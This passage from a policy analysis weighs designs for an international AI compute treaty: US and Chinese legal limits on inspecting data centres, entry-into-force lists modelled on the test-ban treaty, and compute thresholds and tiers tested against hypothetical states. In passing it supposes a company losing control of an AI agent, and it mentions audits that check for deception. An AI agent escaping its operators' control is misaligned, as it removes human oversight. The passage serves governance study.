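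The US president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could abandon it more easily than a treaty. Donald Trump withdrew in 2018 from the Iran nuclear deal, which Barack Obama had concluded without submitting it as a treaty. China might hesitate to expose its data centres in return for American duties that could end with the next election.

Even with an agreement in force, inspectors would need legal authority to enter private data centres. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court found in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation if they chose the site under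 a general plan based on neutral criteria.

A compute threshold would fit that rule well. An inspectorate could show a judge that it visits every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and picks the dates by lot. A challenge inspection would be harder to authorise because it singles out a site on suspicion. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection without the owner's consent. For routine inspections, an administrative warrant is enough.

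Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention then created a broader obstacle by letting the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. That power is hard to reconcile with the treaty's managed-access rules, and it shows how domestic law can weaken an inspection duty after a state has accepted it. Other governments in a compute agreement would need to read the American implementing law as carefully as the agreement itself.

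Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first and build trust while Washington moved slowly. California could require its many AI companies to report incidents or admit auditors, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so it could not exchange inspection rights with China on its own.

Chinese leaders would face fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party leadership supports. The government could also order a company to admit inspectors. But outsiders would find it harder to know whether they were seeing everything, because China's secrecy laws are broad and its press and courts would give them little independent help. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China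 to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

A large data centre brings investment and prestige to a province, so the provincial government might warn the operator about an inspection or help conceal a cluster. In the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution to protect their industries, until Beijing sent in its own inspection teams. An agreement could therefore require the central government to answer for every site and to escort inspectors itself.

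Both countries already admit IAEA inspectors to selected civilian nuclear facilities and chemical weapons inspectors to declared plants. But these inspections rarely cover anything as valuable to the host as an unreleased frontier model.

### After a serious incident

By late November 2026, the two governments had held talks, agreed to create an incident channel and reached an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither had declared its AI clusters to the other or accepted a compute threshold for inspections. Pressure to go further was growing in parts of Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But one House member's call is little evidence that a treaty could win the 67 votes it would need in the Senate.

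Governments might accept much more after a disaster, though the Cold War only partly supports this. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban, which did not require on-site inspections. It took another quarter of a century for the United States to station inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory, under the 1987 INF Treaty, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev led a much more open Soviet government.

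The effect of an AI incident would depend on what people learned from it. If a company lost control of an agent, its government might tighten rules at home and see no need for foreign inspectors. Bessent responded to the Hugging Face attack by blaming OpenAI's management. If one power's spies discovered a secret training run in the other's territory, the failure of self-reporting would make the case for inspection much stronger. The discovery would also make a new promise from the other power harder to believe.

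An incident could also show that the newest models gave their owner a decisive military advantage, for example by disabling an opponent's networks. Each power would then have more to fear from a surprise by the other. But the leader would have more to lose by warning its rival, and might decide to finish first.

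## Can one agreement combine the two designs?

An agreement can name states for one purpose and use thresholds for another. The MIRI drafts base inspections on cluster size but give named states special powers. Drafters could instead use a list of named states to determine when the agreement takes effect or who admits inspectors first. They could also set several thresholds, so that inspectors look more closely at larger sites.

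### Naming the states that must ratify

Suppose duties depend entirely on compute, and the agreement takes effect once any 40 states have ratified it. Birch might ratify while Alder stays out. Inspectors would have access to Birch's data centre but to none of Alder's 2 million H100-equivalents. As under the NPT, some states would have to accept inspections and others would not, even though nobody had planned it. Drafters can prevent this with an entry-into-force list, which names the states that must ratify before anyone has duties.

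The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has such a list. Its main rule, a ban on carrying out nuclear explosions, applies equally to every party. But under Article XIV, reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), the treaty enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified. The negotiators chose these states by a formula. Each was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and took part in the forum's 1996 session. Each also appeared in an IAEA table of countries with power or research reactors.

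Russia would not join without China, and Britain also insisted on the formula, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) called the clause a product of "backroom manoeuvres" aimed at nuclear-threshold states such as India, Pakistan and Israel.

The clause gave each of those states a veto. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India objected that no earlier multilateral treaty had such a provision and that the text set no deadline for nuclear disarmament. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would not sign, "not now, not ever," while the clause remained. When India blocked the text in Geneva, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The Assembly could adopt the text without India's agreement, but the treaty still needed India's ratification to take effect.

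Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified, but the treaty is not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts nine holdouts among the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. There were eight until Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Some holdouts are waiting for others. After a 2007 conference on the treaty, NTI observed that China seemed content to delay until the United States moved first. Fourteen such conferences have met since 1999, but they can only encourage states to ratify, not waive the requirement.

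An agreement is more likely to take effect if fewer named states must ratify it. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, all 44 states on the test ban's list would ratify about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for a list of two. But the United States and China, the two obvious states to name in an AI agreement, are both among the nine holding up the test ban.

Drafters might prefer to bring the agreement into force only once its parties hold a set share of the world's compute, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions. Kyoto entered into force in 2005 without the United States because enough other industrialised countries had ratified. The United States has 72% of AI compute, China 10% and other states 18%, so the parties could meet any requirement up to 90% without China. A higher requirement would make China essential, but it would also let other states that together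 hold a tenth of the world's compute block the agreement. Drafters would have to name both frontier states to be sure of including them without giving others a veto.

An agreement could also let willing states start early. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, and most did. But in an AI agreement, a waiver could bring back the original problem of inspectors in Birch and none in Alder.

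Some work can begin during the wait. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network had 308 certified facilities by August 2026 and was more than 90% complete, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan, CTBTO call for efforts to bring nuclear test ban into force* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. An AI inspectorate in the same position could collect declarations and study satellite images, but it could not enter a data centre to check this information.

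### Starting with the frontier states

Scher and colleagues outline, but do not recommend, a hypothetical path to their agreement that begins with the United States and China.

| Stage | United States and China | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips | Join early talks and perhaps share information |
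| 2 | Open secure channels, disclose major AI systems and data centres to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs | Disclose large data centres and models voluntarily |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test methods of verifying chip use | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | Do the same |
| 5 and 6 | Work out how to build superintelligence safely, then apply the solutions | Do the same |

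The two governments have taken only small steps toward this scenario. The incident channel they agreed to create in September 2026 resembles the secure channels of stage two, but they have not announced any yearly disclosures or notices of training runs. The scenario also has no dates or test for moving from one stage to the next, so either government could stay at stage two indefinitely.

In this scenario the full agreement applies to everyone at stage four. A combined design could instead require Alder to admit inspectors on the first day and any other state to admit them once it crossed a threshold. That order would address one complaint about the NPT, that its weaker members accepted inspection in return for a promise of later action from the strong ones.

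The other states would still have to ratify at the beginning. If Birch waited until it had a large cluster, crossing the threshold would only start a negotiation. A state far below the threshold gives up little by signing early. Birch would give up more, because it already has 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues also propose bringing clusters under monitoring on a timetable that names no states. It starts with the largest clusters and works down.

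| Clusters above | Deadline | Time for a cluster of this size to complete 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the time each size of cluster would need for a forbidden run, assuming, as the draft does, 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. Alder's large clusters and Birch's would come under monitoring on the first day, and Cedar's within 100 days. The order is therefore much the same as if the agreement had named the frontier states, except that Birch gets no head start. The deadlines are weakest for clusters just below each size threshold. An owner with 9,900 chips would have until the tenth day, long enough to complete several forbidden runs.

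### Raising inspection in tiers

Under a single threshold, a site just above it has the same inspection duty as one a hundred times as large. With tiers, the duty could grow with the size of the site, as the number of inspector-days does at nuclear plants.

| Cluster size | Duty |
|---|---|
| 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents | A yearly declaration |
| 1,000 to 50,000 | Also remote monitoring, with cameras and power meters that report to the inspectorate |
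| Above 50,000 | Also resident inspectors |

Cedar would fill in a form once a year, while Alder and Birch would have inspectors living near their largest sites. A tiered agreement like this depends on states accepting closer inspection of more dangerous activities. *Trust but Quantify*, a study by Wan, Miars and colleagues that came out of the Alva Myrdal Centre's April 2026 research event, examined whether arms control has worked that way.

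They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access counted most, with a weight of 2 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover had a weight of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and the use of satellites and other national monitoring counted for less. Readers can change the weights in an interactive version and see how the ranking changes.

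Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but the exceptions are large.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies, which allows observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

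START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet their scores differ by 40 points, nearly three times the average gap between high and low risk. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and able to demand strict checks of each other. They found weaker verification in multilateral treaties, even for equally dangerous weapons.

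The Iran deal required only Iran to open its nuclear sites, and Iran accepted this in return for relief from sanctions, so symmetry does not explain the deal. This suggests that Birch might accept resident inspectors under an AI agreement if it got enough in return, though the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 would make Birch wary of the offer.

The scores also measure a treaty's design, not whether inspectors would catch a cheat. The Antarctic Treaty ranks near the bottom, although it gives observers access to every station at any time. Because the sample has only 31 agreements and the researchers chose the weights themselves, a gap of 14 points is modest evidence that inspection follows risk.

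Wan and colleagues conclude that AI agreements could copy reporting duties and automatic triggers more easily than deep access to systems and training data. The lower tiers are also closer to being ready. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also describes a four-level framework for auditing AI. The top level, which the framework's creators considered not yet feasible, includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant checks for deception.

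States would also have to agree on what evidence can move a site into a higher tier. The test-ban negotiators similarly disagreed over whether evidence from a country's own satellites and spies could justify an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), China argued that allowing it would put most states in an "extremely unequal position" because only a few had such means. The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker" because its military and intelligence agencies might refuse to tell the Senate that the ban was verifiable if such evidence were excluded. An AI agreement could let Alder submit its satellite images but require the inspectorate to confirm them from another source before sending inspectors to live in Birch.

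### Four designs and three events

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all ratify an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban is the same in every version, and only the inspection rule changes:

- **Frontier only:** inspectors visit Alder.
- **Frontier exempt:** inspectors visit every state except Alder, however few chips it has.
- **Pure threshold:** inspectors visit any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
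- **Frontier first:** inspectors visit Alder for the first year, and then any cluster above 10,000.

In the sixth month, the Alder company's lease in Birch ends, and a Birch laboratory uses all 100,000 chips to train a frontier model. The training takes 29 days and breaks the ban. Some years later, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cedar's university could complete in 146 days. Finally, Alder moves 500,000 chips to a military site and claims a national-security exclusion.

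| Design | Inspected at the start | Birch trains a frontier model | A smaller run becomes dangerous | Alder moves training to a military site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only | Alder | Fails, with no inspectors in Birch | Fails in Birch and Cedar | Fails, though inspectors see the chips leave |
| Frontier exempt | Birch and Cedar | Works | Works in Birch and Cedar, fails in Alder | Fails, and inspectors see nothing |
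| Pure threshold | Alder and Birch | Works | Fails in Cedar until the threshold falls | Fails, though inspectors see the chips leave |
| Frontier first | Alder | Fails, because the first year is not over | Fails in Cedar until the threshold falls | Fails, though inspectors see the chips leave |

"Works" means only that inspectors have access and a fair chance of finding the run. By that measure, exempting the frontier state works better in the first two events than its reputation suggests. But the exemption leaves 95% of the three states' compute uninspected from the first day, so Alder could break the ban at any time.

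The frontier-first design fails in Birch because of its timetable. Drafters could fix this by ending the first year early for any state where a developer prepares a run above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. But the fix depends on Birch reporting the plan honestly, and a laboratory that intends to break the ban probably wouldn't do so.

When smaller runs become dangerous, the agreement could lower its threshold from 10,000 to 100 H100-equivalents and bring in Cedar. The ban's threshold would also have to fall, to 10²⁴ FLOP. Based on the earlier estimates of where chips are, a change of that size could raise the number of states covered from 5–12 to 25–45. Tiers would make the transition easier because Cedar would already be filing declarations, and inspectors would know which building to visit.

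They would not know about a second cluster that Cedar had hidden. Its 200 chips would draw only about 140 kilowatts before cooling, which would hardly stand out on a university campus. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips inspectors know about, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden ones. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the third task to become unmanageable first. If the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search only for chips that states had hidden before joining. That is a good reason to start tracking early, whichever states are subject to inspection.

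Small clusters may matter even without better algorithms. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a high threshold would fail sooner.

All four designs fail when Alder uses the exclusion. If inspectors had already counted the chips, Alder's rivals would at least learn that 500,000 had moved, and could press for a declaration or managed access. A cap on excluded capacity would help under any design that inspects Alder, but naming states or adding tiers would not make Alder more willing to accept a cap.

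### What the combinations cost

Each addition gives negotiators more to argue about. A pure threshold needs a number and a way to change it. A combined agreement might also need a list of states that must ratify, a date for the end of the first phase, two or three tier boundaries, and a rule for moving between tiers. An owner could keep a cluster at 49,000 H100-equivalents to stay below the tier that requires resident inspectors, just as it might stay below a single threshold.

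Resident inspection also requires staff. Twenty inspectors at each of 50 sites would be 1,000 people. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so at those rates their pay would total $80 million to $130 million a year, before the inspectorate hired any expensive AI engineers.

Besides costing money, delay may leave the threshold out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which named no states and needed any 65 ratifications, took just over four years to enter into force. Suppose an AI agreement took four years and then spent a year inspecting only Alder. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer would by then need only 1/243 of the original compute for an equally capable model. The first inspectors to reach Birch would be using a threshold set for much less efficient algorithms. Drafters could let the technical body revise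 the numbers before the agreement took effect, but states would then have to ratify without knowing exactly who would be inspected.

Applying the phases and tiers by size from the first day would avoid most of the added delay. The entry list is harder to drop, because it keeps Birch and Cedar from having to accept inspectors while Alder stays outside the agreement. But it also means that if Alder never ratifies, nobody is inspected.
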